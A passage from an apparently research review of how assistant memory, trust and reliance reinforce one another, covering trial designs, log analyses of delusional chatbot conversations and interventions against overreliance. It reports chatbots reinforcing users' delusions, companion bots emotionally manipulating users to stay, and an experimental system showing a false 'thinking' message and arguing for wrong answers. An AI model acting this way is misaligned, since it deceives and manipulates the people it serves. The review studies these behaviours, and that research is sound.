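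This careful null result applies only to memory beyond the summary, which every setting included. The extra memory also rarely affected the replies people read. Even with the complete record, when a user referred to something from an earlier conversation, the model's replies showed memory of it in only 22% of cases. Across all settings, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when the model did use its memory in such cases. That comparison wasn't randomised and covers only 48 conversations, but it suggests that trials should check how much memory changes the replies before concluding that users don't care about it.

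Loops make the results of repeated randomisation harder to interpret. If memory raises Denise's trust on Monday, she brings that trust to Tuesday's conversation, even if memory is off that day. Comparing the two days then understates the effect of memory. A loop depends on this carry-over, so researchers should measure it rather than try to remove it. They could test whether memory on Monday makes Denise open the assistant more often that week. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops methods for estimating such longer-term effects.

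A withdrawal design tests whether memory still sustains trust and use after people have built up a history with an assistant. All participants use an assistant with memory for two months, and are then randomly assigned to keep or lose the feature. If memory was sustaining trust and use, both should fall in the group that lost it. If trust falls but use stays high, habit is probably sustaining use. If neither changes, memory is no longer needed to keep users, though it may have helped attract them.

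Losing a feature may annoy people, which would lower their trust for reasons unrelated to the loop. A less disruptive alternative would be to freeze the memory, so that the assistant kept everything it had stored about Denise by week eight but added nothing new. This would cut only the link from reliance back to personalisation, and she might not notice the change.

The closest published example is *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which studied help with fact-checking in India, Singapore and the United States. It compared people who received different kinds of support, including a chatbot, with a control group that received none. A week later, before any new support, it measured how well they could tell true claims from false ones. In India, performance had fallen further in the chatbot group than in the control group (d = −0.38). The same happened in Singapore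 on questions that people had seen before, but there was no consistent effect in the United States. People who had received only links or static information showed no such fall.

### Staggered releases as natural experiments

Companies often release a feature in one country before another, which lets researchers compare the two without running a trial. Suppose users in the first country go from 10 conversations a week to 14 after getting a memory feature, while users in the second go from 10 to 12 without it. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first and estimates that memory added 2 conversations a week. The effect of a new model released in both countries on the same day would cancel out. The estimate is right only if use would have grown by the same amount in both countries without the memory feature.

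*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applies this method to Change.org, which introduced an AI writing tool region by region. It adjusts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given week. It estimates the effect separately for each week before and after the release. It found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not change how well the petitions did.

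The week-by-week estimates would be especially useful for memory features because they would show whether use jumped once or kept rising, and whether use in the countries was already diverging before the release. A feature that is on by default suits this method, because the result doesn't depend on who chose to switch it on. But companies tend to advertise new features and release several at once, and either could raise use on its own. Usage records also don't measure trust, so this design could show that memory increases reliance but not why.

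### Why randomising memory alone can't prove a loop

Suppose a large trial assigns memory at random and finds that it raises both trust and reliance. The results would be the same whether memory raised reliance through trust or separately, by saving people the trouble of explaining things twice. The mediation test in *Personalized to Persuade* had the same weakness.

To test the middle of the loop, researchers have to change trust by some other means. In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) used a simulated personalised system that recommended ways to study. Over seven days, 171 people received either correct or faulty recommendations, with or without explanations. Participants perceived a faulty recommendation as a violation of trust. A trial of the whole loop could combine such a change with random assignment of memory. However, errors also make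 an assistant less useful, and people might use it less just for that reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias avoids this problem because it leaves the assistant unchanged.

Even then, the trial would have tested only the chain from memory to reliance, not whether reliance in turn affects personalisation and trust. Freezing the memory for a random half of users would test this, because their reliance could no longer change how the system is personalised to them, while the other users' reliance still could.

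Such a trial might need to be very large. In the invented ring with a loop gain of 6%, a steady push from a software update raises trust by 2.5 points if the loop is cut and 2.67 points if it is complete. If people's trust scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need about 56,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a loop gain of 20%, about 1,300 in each group would be enough, but the full difference would take most of a year to appear. Trials of the size that researchers have run so far could therefore detect a strong loop if they lasted long enough, but they could miss a weak one even if it existed in every user.

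## Detecting mutual influence in conversation logs

Conversation logs are much larger than any trial and record who said what first. Researchers can use that order to test whether a user and a chatbot influence each other. The most detailed test so far studied delusions rather than trust, and its participants had all come to harm. Researchers could adapt its method to trust and reliance but would have to change several parts of it.

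### Prediction as evidence of influence

To test whether the assistant's replies lead Denise to blame her brother more, researchers could first use her own earlier messages to predict whether her next message will blame him. They would then add the assistant's earlier messages to the prediction. If this makes it more accurate, the assistant's messages "Granger-cause" hers, a term named after the economist Clive Granger. For the influence to be mutual, her messages must also improve predictions of the assistant's messages.

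The test relies on causes coming before their effects, but one thing can precede and predict another without causing it. Suppose half of Denise's messages are in conversations about her family and half are in conversations about payroll. In the family conversations, she blames her brother in half of her messages and the assistant blames him in half of its replies, each at random and regardless of what the other has just said. In the payroll conversations, neither mentions him.

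When her last message didn't blame him but the assistant's reply did, the conversation must be about her family, so there is a 50% chance that her next message will blame him. When neither did, the chance is 10%. The assistant's replies greatly improve the prediction, although they have no influence on her. Using more of her earlier messages would narrow the gap between the two probabilities, because they would help to reveal the subject. But a bad mood or an argument on the phone could mislead researchers in the same way, and the log may contain no trace of either.

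The test can also miss real influence. If the assistant took Denise's side in every reply, its replies would never vary in this respect, so they couldn't improve predictions of when she would blame her brother, however much they affected her.

### Simulated conversations about a missed lunch

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that users and chatbots can amplify each other's false beliefs. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, as in the earlier model of a Bayesian user and a sycophantic chatbot, the chatbot's agreement makes the user more confident, and the user's next message invites more agreement. The paper uses "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand for the role it plays.

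One study tested for mutual influence in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch, with varying levels of paranoia about it. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's in the next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.450). These figures adjust for each party's own earlier paranoia and for the pairing of user and chatbot, so they don't simply reflect differences between paranoid pairs and calm ones.

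However, the simulated user was also a language model, and language models adapt their replies to the preceding text. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations provide little evidence about human thinking. The results mainly show that GPT-4o-mini writes more paranoid replies after paranoid messages, whether it plays the user or the chatbot.

### A model of 19 people's conversations

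*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta and colleagues (2026), tests the two-way account on real conversations. An experiment that drew people into delusions would be unethical, so the researchers used logs donated by 19 people. Some donors belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and others came through media contacts. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery.

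The logs contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the message expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and figures of speech didn't count. The model used the three preceding messages as context. It flagged 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

The researchers compared a sample of these labels with the majority view of three human raters. When the labeller flagged a person's message, the majority agreed 67% of the time, and the labeller found 80% of the messages the majority considered delusional. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75% and 82%. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

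The statistical model has four pathways of influence: from chatbot to person, from person to chatbot, from the person's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Each pathway has a state, z, which keeps a running total of past delusional messages. The state jumps when the sender endorses a delusion and then decays each time the receiver takes a turn:

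new state = share that survives one turn × (old state + new delusional messages)

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here u is the number of new delusional messages and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns for half the influence to disappear. All states reset to zero when a new conversation begins.

The states then determine how likely the next message is to endorse a delusion. For a message from the person, the equation is

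log-odds = α + β₁ × state from the chatbot + β₂ × state from the person's own messages,

where α is that person's baseline tendency and each β is the strength of a pathway. An increase of 0.7 in the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form.

The table gives the reported strengths and half-lives. The next three columns, calculated from the half-lives, give the share of a single message's influence that remains at each of the receiver's next three turns. The last column gives the average accumulated influence along each pathway, in log-odds.

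| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 22% | 5% | 1% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 42% | 18% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 75% | 56% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 76% | 58% | 44% | 1.09 |

### Strong pushes from people, lasting influence from chatbots

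To test whether chatbots influenced people, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-person pathway from their model and refitted it. The two-way model fitted significantly better (p < 0.001), which is the improvement in prediction that Granger causality requires. But with so many messages, even a slight improvement would be highly significant. The reported fit implies that, averaged over the 180,921 messages people sent, the two-way model gave the observed label a probability only about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did.

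People had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. With typical values and no earlier delusions in the conversation, the chance that a chatbot's next reply would endorse a delusion rose from about 7% to 21% after a delusional message from the person. This effect had almost gone by the third reply. The chance that a person's next message would be delusional rose from about 5% to 8% after a delusional message from the chatbot.

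The chatbot's influence fades more slowly than the person's and becomes the larger of the two after a little over two turns, when both are small. At the third turn, the chatbot's message still raises the person's odds by about 10%, and the person's message raises the chatbot's odds by about 6%. The chatbot's influence therefore lasts a few messages, unless new delusional messages keep renewing it.

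Chatbots kept renewing their influence by sending more than twice as many delusional messages as people did. This helps to explain why their average accumulated influence on people (0.38) was higher than people's influence on them (0.24), although the margins of error overlap.

The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was clearly the largest. It raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages. The chatbots influenced people that strongly in under 1% of people's messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because a person's message can start a delusion, and the chatbot then sustains it by staying consistent with what it has already written.

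### Could the subject of the conversation explain the result?

The model includes a baseline tendency to endorse delusions for each person, but not for each conversation. This could lead to the same error as in the example of Denise's family and payroll conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on these logs, reports 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person. If someone discussed faster-than-light travel in one conversation and dinner in another, delusional messages would cluster in the first. The model could wrongly attribute that clustering to lasting influence, especially the chatbot's influence on itself.

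*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of ordinary users, suggests that the error could be large. People who had questioned a chatbot's previous answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. After removing stable differences between conversations, the estimate fell to −2.9 points. Methods that reduce a known bias in short conversations gave estimates between 2.7 and 7.6 points. Most of the apparent persistence therefore came from some conversations containing more questioning throughout. Giving each conversation its own baseline in the delusion model would show whether that model's results have the same weakness.

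Labelling errors could also make influence appear where there is none. Because the labeller reads the preceding messages, it might label an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user as delusional just because the chatbot's last message was. And when the labeller misses some of a person's delusional messages, the chatbot's replies to them would improve the prediction even if they had no effect on the person, because they help to show what the person believed. Earlier reliance stood in for enthusiasm in a similar way in the panel surveys.

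### An extreme case of stated belief

The logs come from people who reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without evidence of delusions. People who told a chatbot something strange, got a sensible reply and dropped the subject are therefore missing. The sample can help describe how harmful conversations unfold, but not how often they begin. The chatbots were also unrepresentative. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers couldn't identify which model nine participants had used.

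The model measures what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Someone might endorse a chatbot's theory while only playing along. The model also doesn't measure trust or reliance. Denise could trust her assistant completely without ever writing anything delusional.

The closest evidence of reliance in these logs is how long people kept talking. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may have kept people engaged, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to invite them.

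Some participants also tried to preserve a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a message that would maintain its character, pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it, in effect personalising the chatbot by hand. Mehta and colleagues' model can't represent such a loop because its states reset to zero at the start of each conversation.

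### Reading trust and reliance from text

To study ordinary users, researchers would have to replace the delusion labels with signs of trust and reliance. Biswas and Lin looked for such signs in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify the user's next message as checking ("What is your source?"), challenging (offering a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

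In 28.7% of replies to checkable claims, users checked or challenged the answer. The rest can't all be treated as reliance. If Denise asks about a tax deadline and then moves on to another question, she may believe the answer, or she may have looked it up on the government's website. The log would be the same in both cases unless she mentioned looking it up. Biswas and Lin also had only one person review a sample of the labels, and that review couldn't show how many checks the model had missed.

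Even when a log shows a user checking an answer, the check is an uncertain sign of distrust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on views they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answers. That would make checking a useful, if indirect, measure of trust. But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check out of routine, however much they trust the system.

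A change from a user's usual behaviour would be more informative than the behaviour alone. If a user had always asked for sources on tax questions and gradually stopped, her trust in the assistant might have grown. Researchers would still need to check whether the assistant had started to include links without being asked, since that could also explain the change.

Deference is easier to see when a user asks for a verdict, such as whether to take a job, or asks the assistant to write a personal message. But she may not accept the verdict, and "I'll do that" only states an intention. If the assistant advised against the job, a later message saying she turned it down is better evidence that she acted on the advice, though she might have turned it down anyway. The simplest signs of reliance are how many days a week she opens the assistant and how many kinds of decision she brings to it, because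 neither requires interpreting what she wrote.

### Following the same user across conversations

The feedback loop between trust, reliance and influence takes days or weeks. A user may follow some advice on Monday, find on Thursday that it worked, and bring the assistant a bigger decision on Saturday. Researchers can't detect the loop if they treat these conversations as unrelated. They need records that link all of the user's conversations, and a model in which influence fades over days rather than disappearing at the end of each chat. They also need to know what the assistant had stored about the user when it wrote each reply.

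Linked records can also prevent mistakes about trends. Just as average trust can rise because dissatisfied users leave, average use can rise because newcomers ask for more advice, even if no individual user has changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found a pattern of this kind among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They followed about 12,000 people for up to six months and excluded anyone who had used it in the preceding three months, so that most of the sample would be new users.

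Individual users changed little. For example, their messages became only 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Heavy users also differed from light users from the start, so comparing the two would have exaggerated the effect of use. The rising trend in the study of Claude conversations could have a similar explanation.

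This stability is some evidence against a loop that steadily changes most users. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured what people used Copilot for and how they wrote to it, not whether they trusted it or followed its advice. Denise could keep writing the same sort of message while taking the answers more and more seriously.

Conversations in public data are harder to link to individual users. WildChat, one of the collections that Biswas and Lin used, identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. People in one office may share an address, and one person may have several. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users were overrepresented in WildChat and that much of the later data came from automated prompts rather than conversation.

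Model updates can distort trends even when researchers follow the same people. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and finds that people's ways of writing to chatbots settled early but also shifted in response to new model versions. As in surveys, an update could make users and the assistant change together without either influencing the other. Researchers therefore need to know which version wrote each reply and should look for changes that continue between updates.

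### Privacy and false alarms

The linked records that researchers need are also the most revealing. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, personal details such as email addresses had been automatically removed, and anonymous codes replaced names. They published only averages over more than 200 users. These averages protect individuals but would also hide a strong loop that affected only a few people.

Mehta and colleagues' method offers a partial solution because the model needs only yes-or-no labels. A company could label conversations on its own computers and give outside researchers the labels without the text. But the researchers couldn't check the labels, and errors would matter more among ordinary users. At the reported accuracy, the labeller wrongly flags about 6% of user messages that don't endorse a delusion. If only one in 1,000 messages from ordinary users endorsed a delusion and the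 error rate stayed the same, about one flag in 70 would be correct. The error rate might be lower in everyday conversations, but researchers would have to measure it again before using the method.

Mehta and colleagues warn against using their labels to diagnose people, screen populations or restrict accounts automatically. They also note that someone could use similar methods to find and exploit vulnerable users. For research on trust, a safer approach would be to ask volunteers to donate their linked conversations, as ChatGPT users donated their records for Dash and colleagues' study, and to answer a short questionnaire each month. Researchers could then compare what people wrote with how much they said they trusted the assistant, and ask whether they had checked its answers elsewhere.

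## Interventions while a person is using the system

Some interventions are meant to weaken the loop while a person is using the assistant. They may correct how much the person trusts the assistant, keep them from accepting advice just because they trust it, get them to check advice elsewhere, or encourage them to stop for the day. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions in which researchers counted right and wrong decisions, so it concerns individual pieces of advice more than loops.

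### Showing how sure the assistant is

Denise trusts her assistant too much on tax and too little on formulas. If it showed how likely each answer was to be right, she could adjust her trust. How the uncertainty is worded seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

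In one experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a second saw a score for every step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A control group saw none of these. No display reliably improved accuracy, but the shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for every step also used web searches and links less to check the answers, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

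In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which 5,151 people read a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with confidence labels, percentages or sources. These slightly changed how accurate people thought the chatbot was and how much they trusted it, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of which display they saw.

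Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for such weak results. Some took a confidence score to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

The displays can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. A change in attitude may not change behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much.

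### Learning whether the advice was right

People seem to learn more from outcomes than from confidence scores. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record made a detectable difference only to people who got feedback. But people learn slowly even from clear feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes's rule prescribes.

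Suppose Denise expects 80% of the assistant's tax answers to be right and gives that expectation the weight of ten past answers. She then learns that 13 of another 20 answers were right. Under Bayes's rule, she should now expect (8 + 13)/30, or 70%, to be right. If she lowers her estimate by only half that much, she will still expect 75%, when the true figure is 65%.

People also carried some of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Good formulas from the AI could therefore undo part of what Denise learns from its bad tax advice.

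Many outcomes take weeks to become known. An assistant could ask Denise a month later how the pay negotiation went and compare the result with its advice, but there seem to be no trials of such delayed feedback. A drawback is that she would have to open the assistant again and tell it more about her life, which would give it more information to use for personalisation. A reminder in her own calendar to make the comparison herself would avoid this.

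### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to stop very high or low trust from distorting which advice people accept. Participants rated their trust out of 10 after each problem, and the system used these ratings, rather than its own estimate of trust, to decide how to present its next piece of advice.

When trust was 4 or below, the system added a three- or four-sentence explanation supporting its answer and made the person wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In a separate experiment, the system used delays instead of explanations. People with high trust had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, and people with low trust saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared.

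The tasks and group sizes were the same as in their study of trust and switching. The table compares each intervention with an unchanging system at the trust levels that triggered the intervention. Total inappropriate reliance is the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice.

| Measure | Trust | Target error | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
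| Supporting explanation | 0–4 | Rejecting right advice: down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | 9–10 | Accepting wrong advice: down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |
| Pause after the advice | 9–10 | Accepting wrong advice: down | Down | Up |
| "AI is thinking" message | 0–4 | Rejecting right advice: no clear benefit | No clear benefit | No improvement |

All the improvements from counter-explanations were statistically significant, and so were most of those from supporting explanations. Using both kinds, each at the trust level it was designed for, gave the best overall accuracy. Showing an explanation on every problem worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

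The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 60 people. When their trust was low or high, their accuracy on problems where they had disagreed with the model was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without. With adaptive explanations, people with high trust accepted 42.4% of the model's wrong answers instead of 56.4%, and people with low trust rejected 44.4% of its right answers instead of 65.1%.

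These effects are large for such a simple change, but there are several reasons to doubt them. The comparisons select moments by trust score, which the explanations may themselves have changed. Someone whose trust rose because of an explanation would leave the low-trust set, so the two groups' low-trust moments may come from different kinds of people. The 15-second wait could also account for some of the benefit of supporting explanations. The trends were similar when each person's results were averaged separately, but most of those comparisons at low or high trust involved fewer than ten people.

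An ordinary assistant wouldn't have the trust ratings either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring them, such as counting how many of the AI's last five answers were right. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a method finds every moment of low (or high) trust with no false alarms. If a method scored 0.5 and flagged as many moments as there were to find, half of its flags would be false alarms. These methods also used information about which answers had been right, which an assistant usually doesn't have.

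Even a perfect trust reading wouldn't be enough to decide when to intervene, because a score of 9 isn't always too high. If the assistant is right about 95% of formulas, a counter-explanation may only lead Denise to reject a correct formula. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's actual reliability instead of using fixed thresholds.

### Is the remedy another form of personalised influence?

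A system that tracks how much Denise trusts it and changes its advice accordingly is personalising to influence her. Parts of the experiment support this objection. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for the system's answer, even if the answer seemed wrong. A participant who distrusted the AI because it had just made a mistake might therefore get a persuasive case for its next mistake. The "thinking" message was untrue, since the system did no extra reasoning. A company could use the same trust signal to reassure customers who were about to leave.

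Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system models their trust. A defender could add that no presentation of advice is neutral, since doctors with high trust were already accepting more wrong diagnoses from the unadjusted system. On this view, adjusting the advice is acceptable if it helps people judge the advice better, and if they know about the adjustment and can turn it off.

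That reply works better for some of the measures than for others. A pause would probably still help if Denise knew why it was there, whereas a false message about thinking depends on her not knowing. A company has little to gain from abusing counter-explanations, because they give her a reason to doubt the system, but supporting explanations serve the company's interest in being believed. A version that intervened only when trust was high would lose some of the measured benefit but be much easier to defend.

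### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a system's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduced uncritical acceptance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) points out that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

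Answering before seeing the advice gives people something to compare it with, but it is not enough on its own. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason all answered first, yet many still switched to wrong answers. They might have done worse without answering first, but neither study tested that.

Consulting other evidence before the AI may help in a similar way. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four Amazon products for a friend, using an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary swayed people more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had swayed them more. If this holds for personal advice, Denise should ring her friend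 about the job offer before she opens the assistant.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing, in which the questions come after the AI's work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

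The assumptions group overlooked the fewest errors and the what-if group the most. That difference was significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1), and no group differed significantly from the control group. Yet participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. The questions did not significantly change the mental effort participants reported.

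A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result, with 55% lower odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group than in the control group. It also reverses the ranking of all four groups and the comparison between tasks with and without errors, so it may have coded accurate feedback as inaccurate. If so, the assumptions question roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback; otherwise, it reduced them by more than half.

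*AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The measures were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even increase uncritical acceptance.

### Prompts to check

An assistant can also encourage people to check its answers by giving sources or asking questions, though the evidence on sources is mixed. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and others found that sources helped people reject wrong answers, but both sources and explanations could make them less willing to ask follow-up questions. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often don't open the links. In research cited by Biswas and Lin, citations could increase trust even when they only weakly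 supported the answer.

Putting the evidence on the same screen as the answer, for instance in a drop-down panel, may get more people to read it. *Is That Clear?* reports that questions prompting people to reason about an answer have also helped them spot flawed claims. Both approaches require effort from users, who don't always think it worthwhile. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

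This limits how much prompts can help Denise. She can look up a tax deadline in a minute, but she can't look up whether her brother is being selfish.

### Breaks and other people

A break reminder is meant to reduce how often or how long someone uses the assistant, and so how much they reveal to it. Some laws now require such reminders, but the case for them rests more on reasoning than on trials. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their use changes, may indicate dependence better than session length. A reminder after an hour of continuous use would never appear for someone who opens the assistant for 15 minutes every evening. They might learn more from a monthly count of their visits.

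Some companion chatbots discourage users from leaving, and a reminder to take a break would have to compete with their messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. One of its replies included "I exist solely for you, remember?" In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant said her companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

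Referring users to other people could restore the disagreement that Denise loses when she stops ringing her friend. This approach also seems not to have been tested in trials, and AI companions can undermine it. When another participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her.

Making an AI companion more distant can also hurt people. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion during a period of isolation. After an update, the companion's replies became more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. One post can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why an intervention hasn't necessarily helped someone who stops using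 an assistant.

### A small reduction in one link

The ring of four variables illustrates what a modestly successful intervention might achieve. Suppose a forced pause weakens the link from trust to reliance by 20%, while each variable still keeps 80% of its value every week.

In the weaker ring, where every link began with a strength of 0.1, the loop gain falls from about 6% to 5%. A steady push of 1 point a week on personalisation raises reliance by 1.05 points instead of 1.33, which is 21% less. Nearly all of this reduction comes directly from the pause, because the loop was adding so little. Trust falls by only about 1%.

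In the stronger ring, where every link began at 0.3, the loop gain falls from about 5 to 4. The ring still grows without limit, eventually by 8.4% a week instead of 10%, so it doubles about every 8.6 weeks instead of every 7.3. The pause would have to weaken this link by just over 80% to stop the growth without changes to the other links. Weakening all four links by slightly more than a third would also stop it.

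A small reduction in loop gain can stop the growth if the gain is only slightly above the threshold of 1. For example, if every link had a strength of 0.21, the loop gain would be 1.22, and weakening one link by 20% would lower it to 0.97. Nobody has measured the loop gain for real users, so it is not known whether theirs is this close to the threshold.

### Why a measure that works once may not interrupt a loop

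The calculation optimistically assumes that the pause keeps working and affects everyone. It also treats reliance as one quantity. A pause makes Denise less likely to accept advice, but by then she has already typed in the details of the job offer, and the assistant can store them even if she rejects the advice.

An intervention's effect may also fade. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant counter-explanations worked less well because people stopped reading them closely. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who can become less responsive when a system warns them too often. Nobody seems to have studied any of these measures over months of ordinary use, so how fast their effects fade is unknown.

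Users can avoid an intervention by turning it off or switching products. Those who rely on the assistant most may have the strongest reason to do so, because they encounter the intervention most often. Suppose a pause prevents 20% of bad decisions among people who keep it, but the heaviest tenth of users make half of all bad decisions. If those users all switch to an assistant without the pause and make as many bad decisions as before, the pause prevents only 10% of the total. An experiment that assigned everyone to one assistant would not measure the effect of switching.

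An intervention can even increase trust by making the assistant seem candid. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a low-confidence label to mean "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Someone who feels this way may be more careful with answers that carry a warning and less careful with the rest.

Withholding some advice can change how readily people accept the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised some participants on every decision. For others, it withheld advice on a random selection of decisions, and they knew that it advised selectively. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received from the selective adviser,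 while others tended to accept less. Among those who considered themselves knowledgeable, acceptance declined over repeated decisions, but more slowly with the selective adviser.

Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts responded this way because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement, not because the adviser seemed honest. The advice in their experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a less reliable assistant, accepting more of the remaining advice could cancel out the benefit of withholding some. For example, someone who accepts 60% of the advice on 100 decisions follows it 60 times. If the assistant gives no advice on 20 of those decisions and the person accepts 75% of the advice on the other 80, they still follow it 60 times.

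## Changes to memory, training and rules

Developers can change what Denise's assistant has stored about her and how they train it, whereas a pause before she accepts advice changes neither. Some governments have begun to require such changes.

### Memory and warmth as settings

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) treats an assistant's memory and its manner towards the user as settings that developers can adjust. Manner would include warmth and agreement. The paper argues that people take the assistant's answers as testimony, and that the settings affect how much weight they give that testimony.

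In statistics, that weight is called precision, and it is higher for sources that seem less likely to be far off. A person who combines their own estimate with the assistant's arrives at

new estimate = (p₀ × own estimate + p₁ × assistant's estimate) / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the precisions the person gives to each. Suppose Denise expects her father home in 3 weeks and the assistant suggests 6. If p₀ is 4 and p₁ is 1, she will now expect 3.6 weeks. If a warm reply that recalls his operation doubles p₁, she will expect 4 weeks, although the assistant has given her no new evidence.

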